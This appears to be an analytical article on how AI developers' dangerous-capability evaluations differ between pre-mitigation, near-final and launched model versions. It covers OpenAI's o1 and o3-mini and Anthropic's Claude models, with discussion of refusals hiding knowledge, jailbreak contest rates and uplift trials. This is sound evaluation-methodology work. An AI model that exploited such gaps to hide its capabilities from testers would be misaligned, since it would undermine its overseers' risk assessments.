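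The long-form biology questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. At every stage except the first, pre-mitigation o3-mini either passed more than 20% of the time or at twice GPT-4o's rate. The safety-trained version reliably refused to answer. But it scored 53%, above the average human score, on 350 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Safety training had clearly not removed its knowledge of virology, although choosing an answer is easier than writing a workable procedure.

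The nuclear tests of o1 are the best evidence that refusals can hide knowledge a model still has. OpenAI gave the pre-mitigation and safety-trained versions 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert knowledge of topics such as improvised nuclear devices and the illicit acquisition of radioactive material. The two versions scored about the same, and the safety-trained version got 70%. But when human experts asked for help with developing weapons in open conversation, the safety-trained version refused every prompt for which the experts had rated the pre-mitigation version's help a medium or high risk. An evaluator who ran only the conversations might have concluded that o1 knew little about the subject.

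Something similar happened with persuasion. In 47.1% of comparisons, people judged short political messages from pre-mitigation o1 more persuasive than GPT-4o's, just below parity. The safety-trained version refused to write any, because OpenAI had added refusals for political persuasion. But it still argued well on a task that didn't trigger those refusals. On posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it was more persuasive than about 80 to 90% of human replies. That test measures a related but different skill, but the result makes a loss of persuasive ability unlikely.

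The two versions mostly scored about the same on coding and machine-learning work, which gives a model little reason to refuse. The competition test used 75 past contests, so o1's drop from 27% to 24% is a difference of about two contests and could well be chance.

The tacit-knowledge test may show a real loss of capability. Safety-trained o3-mini was the only model tested that did not score above 63%, a score that would put a human expert in the top fifth. OpenAI doesn't report how many questions the model refused, so refusals could explain some or all of the gap. ProtocolQA also tests laboratory troubleshooting, and the safety-trained version scored 5 points higher on it. The two results suggest small differences in training, or noise, more than a general loss of laboratory skill.

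### Why a pre-mitigation model can score lower

Chance is part of the reason a model can score higher on a dangerous-capability test after safety training. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the difference between 18% and 23% is about five questions. If each version answered each question once, the difference would have a standard error of roughly 5 points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Safety-trained o1 also scored higher than its pre-mitigation version on this test, but by only about 2 points.

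Chance can't explain o1-preview's rise from 0% to 100% at finding the Ebola file. OpenAI doesn't explain this result, but it says its pre-mitigation models "have different post-training procedures from our launched models". A pre-mitigation model therefore differs from the released model in more than its refusals. For instance, it may have had less practice with certain tools or answer formats, so a test would bring out less of its ability.

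The name "pre-mitigation" may also be misleading, because it suggests an earlier stage of the same training run. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a developer may train skills and refusals together, as xAI did with Grok 4 Fast. In that case, no snapshot from just before safety training exists.

Developers often treat a helpful-only model's score as a ceiling on what the released model could do if someone got past its refusals. In terms of the earlier formula, this requires:

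c_h × e_h × (1 − r_h) ≥ c × e

A helpful-only model's measured score can be lower than what the released model would score if it never refused. This can happen because the helpful-only model missed some useful training, because testers elicited less of its ability, or because it still refuses. For o3-mini on ProtocolQA, the helpful-only model scored 18%, while the released model would have scored at least 23% without refusals, so the helpful-only score was not an upper limit. On ordering DNA, the helpful-only score of 92% may have been close to one.

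Testers can't assume that a model labelled "pre-mitigation" will cooperate with everything. OpenAI trained pre-mitigation o3-mini not to refuse even when an answer would be unsafe, but on a set of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, it still avoided unsafe output 81% of the time. The safety-trained version did so 93% of the time, and GPT-4o, which was already public, only 67%. Some of the safe output may have been harmless answers rather than refusals. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's models "without guardrails" also kept refusing some requests in hacking tests.

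Testing both versions and taking the higher score on each task is a sensible precaution. OpenAI did this in a chart of o1's agentic results, though it gave ease of display as the reason. When scores are noisy, picking the higher one tends to overstate ability slightly, which is the safer error when trying to rule out danger. OpenAI still describes all of these results as lower bounds, because better prompts, tools or further training could bring out more ability. Its safety advisers were also cautious about refusals, and gave the safety-trained versions of o1 and o3-mini the same risk ratings as the pre-mitigation ones.

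### Estimating hidden capability from outside

Outside researchers rarely have access to a version of a frontier model that doesn't refuse. Bowen and colleagues worked around this by asking four released models for chemical weapons knowledge in two ways. They first used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of knowledge that could help someone make chemical weapons. Models almost never refuse these questions, so the score roughly measures their knowledge. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

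OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice chemistry questions, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 45%. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the open-ended requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. If a test used the open-ended requests and counted refusals as failures, o1 could score no higher than about 15% and GPT-4o could reach about 50%, even though the two models scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions.

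The open-ended results are rough, since 10–15% of 39 is only four to six requests. The multiple-choice score is a weak proxy for dangerous capability, because a model may recognise the right answer without being able to guide someone through a synthesis. All four models were released versions, so the study didn't compare any of them with a real pre-mitigation version.

Further training can undo refusals. In a separate experiment with five open Llama models, Bowen and colleagues found that versions with most of their refusals removed scored within 2 points of the originals on the multiple-choice questions, as one would expect if safety training had left the knowledge in place. Accuracy on the open-ended requests showed no clear trend, and the automatic grader was unreliable. For some models, it reported more correct answers than the refusals should have allowed.

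Bowen and colleagues conclude that developers should report results both with and without safety measures. When they reviewed company practice in early 2025, they found that OpenAI's o1 system card came closest to this. Google had published dangerous-capability results only for the safety-trained Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic mainly tested "low-refusal" versions without stating how often these still refused. One objection is that if a model can't do something dangerous even without refusals, its refusals hardly matter, so that result alone is enough. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers still need to know whether their safeguards work before they build a more capable model.

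### Does safety training reduce general ability?

Safety training could also make a model worse at everything, including dangerous tasks. The o3-mini card reports a fairly direct measurement of this in a reasoning model, for which OpenAI gave both versions the MMLU knowledge test in 14 languages. The safety-trained version scored lower in eight languages, higher in five and the same in one. Its average score was 0.14 percentage points lower, and its largest drop was 1 point, in Yoruba. If safety training reduced o3-mini's general knowledge, the reduction was tiny. But a multiple-choice exam could miss damage to long chains of reasoning, and other differences in the two versions' post-training may have offset a small loss.

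The order of training can matter much more. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to decline both harmful requests and questions they didn't know the answer to. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests well but lost a substantial amount of general ability, which the reverse order largely preserved.

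Refusals may partly explain this fall in general ability. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can suppress answers in general when knowledge training follows it. If so, the models may have declined ordinary exam questions they could have answered.

Their study of the models' internal activity makes this plausible. They used sets of four matched prompts: a harmful request, an unanswerable question, and an acceptable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they measured the average difference in internal activity between the prompts that called for refusal and their acceptable versions. At the layer where the two differences matched best, their cosine similarity was 0.70–0.79, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. A simple classifier trained to detect harmful requests also distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained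 to detect unanswerable questions was only 58–63% accurate at distinguishing harmful requests from acceptable ones.

This means that "I don't know" in a test record is not reliable evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. It also means that a snapshot taken between two rounds of refusal training could differ substantially from the released model, even if the developer adds no new skills. But the models were small, and the researchers used only one training method for each kind of refusal, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier models.

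Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found no obvious loss in standard test scores when they added safety material during pretraining. They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and introduced refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts at different points. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% with safety material from the start, 36.7% when it began 20% of the way through, 35.6% when it began 60% of the way through, and 36.1% without any.

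However, that last model had trained only on text with the harmful content filtered out, so the experiment doesn't show how safety material compares with ordinary unfiltered training. It also provides little evidence about reasoning, because even the best version solved only 7.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which left little room for a decline.

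## How did OpenAI's scores change between near-final and launched versions?

OpenAI's clearest comparison is for o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, whose launched version did considerably better than its near-final one. The launched version fixed 41% of a set of real software bugs, up from 28%, and its success rate on the easiest hacking challenges was 43%, up from 27%. Weaker evidence suggests that the full o1 model, from December 2024, also improved. The published figures for o3-mini, from January 2025, can't be compared fairly. All three models are far less capable than current ones, so the sizes of these gaps are mainly of historical interest. But the likely cause, better instruction following, could affect any model that keeps training after its tests.

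### Which version did each test use?

OpenAI's near-final versions were late snapshots that already had safety training. For the September system card, OpenAI tested a near-final o1-preview for dangerous capabilities, then reported some new scores for the final version. The PDF of the December card mentions only a near-final o1, but OpenAI names two snapshots in the web edition and lists which tests it ran on each. It gives a similar list for o3-mini.

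| Model | Near-final version | Launched version |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | All dangerous-capability tests | New scores on hacking, SWE-bench Verified and ProtocolQA |
| o1 | Dangerous-capability tests, outside red teaming | Refusals and other safety behaviour, reasoning transcripts, languages |
| o3-mini | Outside red teaming, two persuasion tests with human judges | Everything else, with one exception |

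Red teaming is open-ended testing by people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. The exception for o3-mini is a software test on a "non-final" version, which matters for the model's risk rating.

The December card therefore has no dangerous-capability scores for the launched version of o1. OpenAI says the later changes were incremental, kept the same base model, and made o1 better at following formats and instructions. It judged that the earlier results still applied. For o3-mini, OpenAI made the narrower claim that its risk recommendations remained valid. That claim is easier to defend because a score far from the threshold can change a lot without making the risk rating wrong.

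A "near-final" version can also exist weeks before release. The near-final o3-mini was already in a public jailbreaking contest on 4 January 2025, almost four weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card.

### The pairs of scores

The table sets near-final scores beside launched ones, with anything else that changed between the two measurements.

| Model and test | Near-final | Launched | What else changed |
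|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, high-school hacking challenges | 26.7% | 43.0% | Nothing reported |
| o1-preview, collegiate hacking challenges | 0% | 0% | Nothing reported |
| o1-preview, professional hacking challenges | 2.5% | 7.3% | Nothing reported |
| o1-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 28.4% | 41.4% | Nothing reported |
| o1-preview, ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | 73.1% | 81% | Nothing reported |
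| o1-preview, political persuasion, win rate against GPT-4o | 54% | Below 50% | A newer GPT-4o as opponent |
| o1-preview, share of human Reddit replies it out-persuades | 82% | About 80–90% | Launched score given only as a range |
| o1, SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | 48% | Possibly details of the setup |
| o1, successful jailbreaks in a public contest | 5–6% | 1.9% | Topics and rules for success |
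| o3-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 61% | 39% | Different tools |

Only the first five rows come close to a controlled comparison. All five concern one model, and three are levels of the same hacking test.

### o1-preview: the best comparison

The hacking test uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into deliberately vulnerable software and find hidden text. OpenAI chose over a hundred of them at three levels of difficulty. The model had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and could take up to 60 rounds of tool use in each attempt. It got 12 attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if at least one succeeded.

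The launched version solved 16 percentage points more of the high-school challenges than the near-final version did. It also solved almost three times as many of the professional ones, a gain of about five percentage points. OpenAI doesn't report how many challenges there were at each level, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for either figure.

SWE-bench Verified provides stronger evidence because it is larger. OpenAI used 477 of its tasks, each a real problem reported in a public software project. o1-preview had not been trained to run code or edit files, so OpenAI used Agentless, an openly available program that handles those steps and asks the model for a fix. The 13-point rise means about 62 more tasks solved. If the two runs were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

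The change also reversed o1-preview's ranking against GPT-4o, an older model without o1-preview's training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of a slightly larger set of tasks. The near-final version of o1-preview scored lower, so that result alone would have made it look worse than GPT-4o at software engineering. The launched version beat GPT-4o by 8 points.

OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix laboratory protocols. It counted a question as correct if the model's most common answer over 32 tries was right. The launched version scored 8 points higher than the near-final one, answering about eight more of the 108 questions correctly. The standard error is nearly 6 points, so the rise could be chance. OpenAI still calls the rise a "nontrivial uplift", the same words it uses for the hacking and software repair results.

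These gains probably exaggerate the typical change across all the tests. OpenAI says it "noted where appropriate" the final model's slight further improvements on several tests. It gives no final scores for the others, including those on cloning workflows, manipulation and machine-learning interview questions. Those scores may have stayed the same or fallen, or OpenAI may not have rerun the tests. If OpenAI published new scores only where the model improved, the published gaps would all be positive even if late training had no effect on average.

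This kind of selection weakens the claim that launched versions usually score higher. But it can't explain a 13-point rise on 477 tasks, so it hardly affects the claim that they can score much higher.

OpenAI found that the pre-mitigation and launched versions scored about the same on hacking, so the earlier version would have been a good guide to the launched one. It would have slightly understated the launched version's scores on the other two tests, by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.5 points on ProtocolQA, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

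These score differences didn't change the risk ratings. OpenAI still rated o1-preview's hacking risk as low, which is plausible for a model that solved none of the collegiate challenges and 7% of the professional ones. The same 16-point rise would matter much more for a model just below a risk threshold.

### Do the December figures confirm the gap?

In December, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 50%, 25% and 16% on high-school, collegiate and professional hacking challenges. These scores were 23, 25 and 13.5 points higher than the near-final version's scores in September. The gains can't be attributed to late training alone, because OpenAI had also updated its test method in the meantime.

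In the December card's section on persuasion, OpenAI notes that the o1-preview results "in this system card" come from the deployed version, not the near-final one. If this also applies to the hacking results, September's final scores and December's scores come from the same weights, and the new method alone added 7 points at high-school level, 25 at collegiate level and 9 at professional level. At two of the three levels, this is more than the change from the near-final to the launched version. OpenAI describes the differences from September as slight, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 0% to 25% at collegiate level.

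The SWE-bench Verified results support a broad reading of the note. In December, OpenAI reported 41.3% for o1-preview, which is close to September's final score of 41.4% and well above the near-final 28.4%. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the pre-mitigation score rose from 38.4% to 41.3% between the same two cards, so the scoring rule or ordinary noise may have shifted results by a few points.

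The biology results suggest the opposite. Both cards include a table of several models' success rates on three tasks, such as ordering DNA and finding a virus genome. All 27 figures in the September table reappear unchanged in December. Many are zeros, but several are one or two successes in ten attempts, and those would probably have changed if OpenAI had rerun the tests. It seems more likely that OpenAI copied the old table, including the near-final o1-preview results, in which case the note can't be true of the whole card.

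The hacking figures changed, so OpenAI must at least have rerun or rescored that test, and it would naturally have used the deployed version for a new run. The best estimate of the effect of late training still comes from comparing the pair of results in the September card. The December figures are a warning that revising a test can change a score more than revising the model does.

### Instruction following as the likely cause

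The near-final o1 did worse at hacking than the older o1-preview. It solved 46% of high-school challenges, 13% of collegiate ones and 13% of professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributes the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following.

This is plausible because an agent's commands have no effect unless they are valid. For example, OpenAI's autonomy tests used a simple program that extracts Python commands from the model's answer and runs them. A model that writes enough badly formed commands will use up its attempt.

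Badly formed commands can lower the score even with 12 attempts per challenge if success is rare. If all high-school challenges are equally hard and attempts are independent, a 26.7% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts implies a success rate of about 2.6% per attempt, and a 43% chance implies about 4.6%. The whole rise in the September card could then be explained if the near-final o1-preview wasted 44% of its attempts on badly formed commands and the launched version wasted none. Real challenges vary in difficulty, and if the model could never solve some of them, the share of wasted attempts would have to be larger. The calculation shows only that better formatting could account for the rise without any new knowledge of hacking.

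In the formula m = c × e × (1 − r), this would be an increase in e, the share of the model's ability that the test brings out. If so, a tester might have closed much of the gap without further training by writing a program that repaired or rejected bad commands before they used up one of the model's turns.

OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown of o1's failed attempts, so outsiders can't check the explanation directly. Other results in the same card are fairly consistent with it. The near-final o1 did about as well as o1-preview where it only had to answer questions. On BioLP-Bench, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory protocols, it scored 33–34%, compared with 36% for o1-preview. On open-ended questions about undocumented laboratory know-how, it scored slightly higher. METR tested an earlier o1 snapshot and judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including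 failures to use tools correctly.

Instruction following doesn't explain everything, however. Given ten attempts at each of the 75 machine-learning competitions, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them and the near-final o1 in 24%. OpenAI found that the two did about equally well with fewer attempts. If o1 had been wasting attempts on formatting, it should have done worse on single attempts too. It looks more like o1's attempts varied less, so that it kept succeeding at the same competitions while o1-preview's successes were spread over more of them. The gap is only about ten competitions, so some of it may be chance.

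If OpenAI's explanation of the hacking scores is right, the 46%, 13% and 13% published in the December card are probably underestimates for the o1 that people used, because OpenAI improved instruction following and format following between the near-final version and the launched one. OpenAI could still have been right that the risk rating applied, since the near-final scores were low and o1-preview, which was better at following instructions, had also received a low rating.

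### What later figures exist for the launched o1?

A hacking score for the launched o1 would help show whether performance changed from the near-final version. The o3-mini card lists o1's hacking results for comparison, but these are the near-final scores, which OpenAI took from its earlier cards without rerunning the test. OpenAI had since repaired or updated a few challenges (less than 10%), so o3-mini's own results of 61%, 21% and 21% aren't strictly comparable with o1's.

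SWE-bench Verified is more informative. The near-final o1 scored 40.9% in December, and OpenAI listed o1 at 48% in January. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. Both system cards describe using the same program, Agentless, with five tries at each problem and the same averaging method. The two scores therefore probably give a valid comparison of the near-final o1 with a later public version, which scored about 7 points higher.

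It is less certain than the o1-preview result for two reasons. First, the difference is a little over twice its standard error if the runs were independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Second, OpenAI doesn't say which version of o1 scored 48%. The web edition of the December card mentions "releases", in the plural, after the near-final version, so the January figure may come from a model that OpenAI had updated since the first launch on 5 December. In that case, the difference would include the effect of those updates as well as any changes made before launch.

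OpenAI's general note about live models doesn't show which other o1 figures are new. The o3-mini card gives o1 59% on virology troubleshooting, 83% on finding the Ebola genome without browser tools, and 17% on finding it with them. All three are identical to December's near-final results. OpenAI acknowledges copying only the hacking scores, but it may well have copied these too. An unchanged score in a later card is poor evidence that a model's ability stayed the same, because the score may have been copied rather than measured again.

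### Refusals and persuasion

The cards also contain some evidence on whether late training made the models refuse more, but every comparison has a serious flaw.

Human testers of o1-preview wrote most of their jailbreaks while working with earlier versions. OpenAI then tried the same prompts on o1-preview, which generally resisted them better than the earlier versions had. Some of that improvement may be real, but the method favours the later model. Testers adapt their prompts to the weaknesses of the version they are using, so those prompts will often work less well on the next version, even if it is no safer overall. A fair comparison would also need jailbreaks that testers developed against the final version.

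o1 was tested in two public jailbreaking contests run with Gray Swan, a company that organises such tests. OpenAI reports that in the first, about 6% of attempts to get harmful text from the near-final version succeeded, as did 5% of attempts using images and 5% of attempts to get malicious code. In January's contest, 1.9% of attempts against o1 succeeded. GPT-4o's rates were similar in both contests, at roughly 3.5–6% and then 4%, so the drop for o1 might suggest that its refusals had become firmer.

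But the contests covered different topics. The first covered violence, self-harm and malicious code. The second kept self-harm and added illicit advice, extremism and political persuasion, and o1 was specially trained to refuse political persuasion. OpenAI also applied a stricter rule in January, when an answer had to trigger an automatic filter and pass a second check for usable instructions or harmful content. The fall from 5–6% to 1.9% may be due more to these differences than to any change in o1.

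The persuasion scores are also hard to compare, because OpenAI changed the version of GPT-4o that o1-preview was tested against. In September, people preferred the near-final o1-preview's political messages to GPT-4o's about 54% of the time. In December, the deployed version won less than half the time against a newer GPT-4o trained on more user preferences. The drop may mean that the snapshot overstated the launched model's persuasiveness, or o1-preview may have stayed just as persuasive while GPT-4o improved. The test on Reddit posts shows no sign of a drop. The near-final version was more persuasive than 82% of human replies, and OpenAI puts the deployed version at about 80–90%.

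o1's results on political persuasion are harder still to interpret. In December, only the pre-mitigation version had a score, 47.1%, because the safety-trained one refused. Eight weeks later, OpenAI reported that "o1" won 53.3%, without stating which version it meant. It could have been another pre-mitigation version or a public version that no longer refused these particular requests.

### o3-mini and the score from a different version

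OpenAI did most of its dangerous-capability testing of o3-mini on the launched version, an improvement on its practice with o1. It ran two persuasion tests only on the near-final version, so neither has a launched score to compare with. Both tests needed human judges, and the Reddit test alone used 3,000 ratings. OpenAI doesn't say why it didn't repeat them, but the reason was probably time.

OpenAI did not repeat the red teaming on the launched version either. When testers compared answers side by side, they rated the near-final o3-mini about as safe as o1. It refused 56% of their requests, compared with 63.5% for o1 and 34% for GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that the later training was too slight to invalidate these findings. That may be correct, but readers have to rely on the company's judgement because it did not retest even a sample of the same requests.

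The only apparent pair of scores is from SWE-bench Verified, where a non-final o3-mini scored 61% and the launch candidate 39%. Comparing them directly is misleading because OpenAI gave the non-final version an internal set of tools for editing files and debugging over many steps, while the launch candidate used Agentless. OpenAI describes the two versions as only slightly different, so the tools probably account for most of the 22-point gap. Without a run of both versions in the same setup, nobody outside the company can tell whether the launch candidate itself was better or worse at these tasks.

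This matters because o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to receive a medium rating for autonomy, the ability to act on its own in ways that could help it gain resources or improve itself. OpenAI attributes the rating particularly to SWE-bench Verified. The launch candidate's 39% can hardly have been decisive, since o1 scored 48% with the same program and was rated low. OpenAI almost certainly relied more on the 61%, so a central piece of evidence for the launched model's rating came from a version that OpenAI did not launch.

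Using a snapshot this way is reasonable when deciding to raise a rating. The medium rating was justified if the launched version was at least as capable, and erred on the side of caution if it was slightly weaker. To decide against a high rating for o3-mini, OpenAI needed evidence that the model could not do realistic AI research. It relied on the launched version's poor results, including its 0% score on reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes.

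OpenAI measured the 0% on the launched version of o3-mini, but suspects that formatting mistakes and poor instruction following caused it. The score is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to do research.

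## What did Anthropic find when it tested several snapshots of one model?

Anthropic reports that different snapshots of the same model were strongest in different domains, but it published few of the scores behind this. In its 2025 system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Claude 4 models, only one dangerous-capability test has a result for both an earlier snapshot and the final model. The earlier snapshot did much better, quite possibly by luck. To avoid relying on an unusually weak version, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version achieved. This makes automated test results somewhat less likely to understate capabilities. Taking the highest score doesn't help with trials on human participants, because Anthropic often ran those only on an earlier snapshot.

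### Six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, describes a new approach in which the company ran dangerous-capability tests throughout training, rather than waiting for the finished model, to see how the capabilities developed. Starting early also gave the company time to adapt the tests to "extended thinking", a new mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

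Anthropic tested an early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. It generally ran every test on every version, but prioritized later snapshots because they were more likely to resemble the model it would release.

Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on tests of hacking or autonomy. Anthropic noticed the same pattern in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and again in Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

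Chance alone could easily produce this pattern. If six versions are equally able and each has the same chance of coming top in any of three domains, there is a 56% chance of three different winners and only a 1 in 36 chance that one version comes top in all three. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether the versions really had different strengths.

Real differences between the snapshots are still plausible. The early snapshot was taken before most of post-training, and the helpful-only versions were trained differently from the rest. In the open Olmo models, late reinforcement learning improved mathematics while factual recall got worse, so a late snapshot could well be better at hacking and slightly worse at biology than an earlier one.

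Anthropic used the results to set the model's AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines the safeguards it needs. A model requires the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of the four types above. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer choose the level. They, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust received a report with the highest score any version achieved on each test. The public card mostly gives the final model's scores, so outsiders did not see the same evidence as the decision-makers.

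### What the highest-score rule adds

Every test score contains some chance error, and the highest of several scores is likely to include a lucky one. If six versions are equally able and their errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest score exceeds the true value by about 1.27 standard errors on average. The excess is 0.56 standard errors with two versions and 1.54 with ten.

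For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 scored 45%, plus or minus 8 points, on a test of creative problem-solving in biology. If 8 points is the standard error and 45% is the true value, the highest score of six equally able versions would average about 55%. All six would score below 45% only once in 64 times, compared with half the time for a single version. Using the highest score therefore gives a useful margin to a developer trying to rule out a danger.

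The margin is smaller in practice because the versions all answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain unusually hard questions, every version's score will be too low. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average excess is:

1.27 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.90 standard errors.

More caution also means more false alarms. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error below a threshold. A single test would put it above the threshold 16% of the time. If Anthropic tested six equally able versions with independent errors, at least one would exceed the threshold 65% of the time. That false-alarm rate is reasonable if it only leads to closer scrutiny, but it could be expensive if the company had to add strict safeguards automatically.

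The rule can also combine the strengths of different versions. When Sonnet 4 refused part of one virology task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version's result for that part. This is sensible when estimating an upper limit, although the total may be higher than any one version could achieve.

The highest-score rule works best when the final model is one of the versions tested, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's automated tests. The highest score then can't be lower than the final model's own, so it reflects any improvement up to release. If testing stops earlier, the only protection against underestimating the final model is the amount by which chance raises the highest score, which doesn't depend on how much the model will still improve.

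OpenAI's o1-preview shows how little protection that is. The near-final version's score on software repair had a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest score of six such versions would have been about 2.6 points too high on average, but the launched version scored 13 points higher than the near-final one. A larger test would have had a smaller standard error and so offered even less protection against such a gain.

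### Carrying human trials over to the final model

Automated tests can't directly measure how much a model helps people, so Anthropic also ran trials with human participants. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

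| Participants | Average score without the model | Average score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside participants | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1 |

Anthropic calls the ratio "uplift". It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 an acceptable risk and an uplift of 5 or more a significant additional risk. One staff member scored 91% with the model, but nobody in either group wrote a convincing plan without critical errors.

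Anthropic ran the trials on an earlier snapshot and didn't repeat them on the final model. It did check that the final model's scores on all the automated tests fell within the distribution of the snapshot's scores. It didn't publish the two sets of scores, so outsiders can't judge how close they were.

A check like this could miss a real improvement. Suppose the snapshot averages 60% on a test, and its score typically varies by 6 points from run to run. A final model that scored 68% would be 8 points better but still within the snapshot's range. Checking each test separately could also miss a consistent pattern. The final model's scores on ten independent tests might all be within range, but if the two versions were equally able, it would beat the snapshot's typical score on at least nine of them only about 1% of the time.

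A stronger check would set a limit in advance, such as 5 points, and require evidence that the final model's score had not risen by more than that. The check only needs to cover increases when the aim is to rule out a danger.

Refusals could also have hidden an improvement, because the trial used a version without safeguards and the final model had learned to refuse harmful requests. This was probably not a large problem, because Anthropic found with Opus 4 that most of its dangerous-capability tests were too dry and technical to provoke refusals.

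### Do automated scores predict help given to people?

Even if two versions have the same automated scores, one may help people more than the other. A participant who spends two days with a model needs it to explain things clearly, notice mistakes and keep track of a long project. Multiple-choice questions measure little of this, and later training could improve these skills without changing the scores.

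Anthropic's results for different models show how much depends on the choice of automated test. The table gives figures from Anthropic's Claude 4 card.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Creative biology | 41% | 37% | 45% |
| Virology task 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | – | 0.635 | 0.720 |
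| Uplift in the human trial | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The three models scored about the same on the first two tests, even though Opus 4 gave people much more uplift than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The virology tasks, which require many steps of design and laboratory planning, did distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. Long practical tasks therefore look like a better basis than questions about knowledge or creativity for applying the results of a human trial of one model to another, though three models are too few to be confident.

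The comparison has other weaknesses. People graded the 33 weapons-related questions by hand, and Anthropic considers the scores unreliable. It originally reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not 18. Equal scores are also better evidence of equal helpfulness for two snapshots from one training run than for two separate models, because the snapshots have much more in common.

Repeating the human trial would have given only a rough answer. Anthropic doesn't report how many people took part in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials or what the plus-or-minus figures mean. If each group had ten people and the figures are standard deviations, the standard error is almost 7 points for the average of 50% and about 9 points for the difference between two such trials, so a second trial could have missed a gain of 15 points. Automated tests measure small changes more precisely, but they measure something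 less relevant.

The results also depended heavily on the grading. By the time of the Claude 4 card, Deloitte had updated its marking scheme, which cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured uplift by more than a quarter, from 2.1 to 1.53, although the model had not changed.

### How much room for error was there?

A small gap between the snapshot and the final model matters only if the result is close to a threshold. Outside participants would have had to average about 67% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17 points more than they did, to reach an uplift of 2.8. Anthropic could therefore tolerate a fairly large error in assuming the two versions were equivalent.

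Sonnet 4's result was even further below the threshold. Its trial also used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic describes as "likely less capable" than the final model. Participants averaged 42% with it and 25% without it, so the final model would have needed to raise the average to 70% to reach an uplift of 2.8. Opus 4, a considerably stronger model, raised it only to 63%. Late training would have had to improve Sonnet 4 by more than the difference between the two models, which is very unlikely. Anthropic was therefore right to treat Sonnet 4 as below the threshold, even though the snapshot probably understated the final model's capabilities.

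Opus 4 itself was only 7 points short of the 70% mark, so a modest error in the trial or a small difference between versions could have put it over. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and applied them as a precaution.

Opus 4.5 came even closer to a threshold in a harder trial for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. Experts with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, again with help from a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. They averaged 66.8%, which was 1.97 times the average of people who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of more than 2 times would be an important sign of growing capability. The control group's average was therefore about 34%, so one more percentage point in the assisted group's average would have been enough to cross the threshold.

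Anthropic cites automated scores as evidence that the snapshot performed "equivalently to the released model". Comparing such scores could not establish equivalence to within a single point, and the trial wasn't that precise either. The published uplift of 1.97 is therefore poor evidence that the released model's uplift was below 2.

Anthropic based its decision not to require ASL-4 safeguards on this figure and also on a second mark, fewer than 4.5 critical errors per protocol. Participants made 5.8 on average. Anthropic considers both marks very conservative, since a single critical error would probably make a protocol unusable. Still, it acknowledged that the evidence for ruling out the higher threshold was less clear than it would have liked.

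### The scores Anthropic published

The table below compares results for earlier or helpful-only versions with those for the final model. It also includes tests for which Anthropic used several versions but reported one score.

| Domain and test | Earlier or helpful-only version | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | |
| Weapon-planning trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% and 57% | Not tested |
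| Weapon-planning trial, Sonnet 4 | 42% | No score given |
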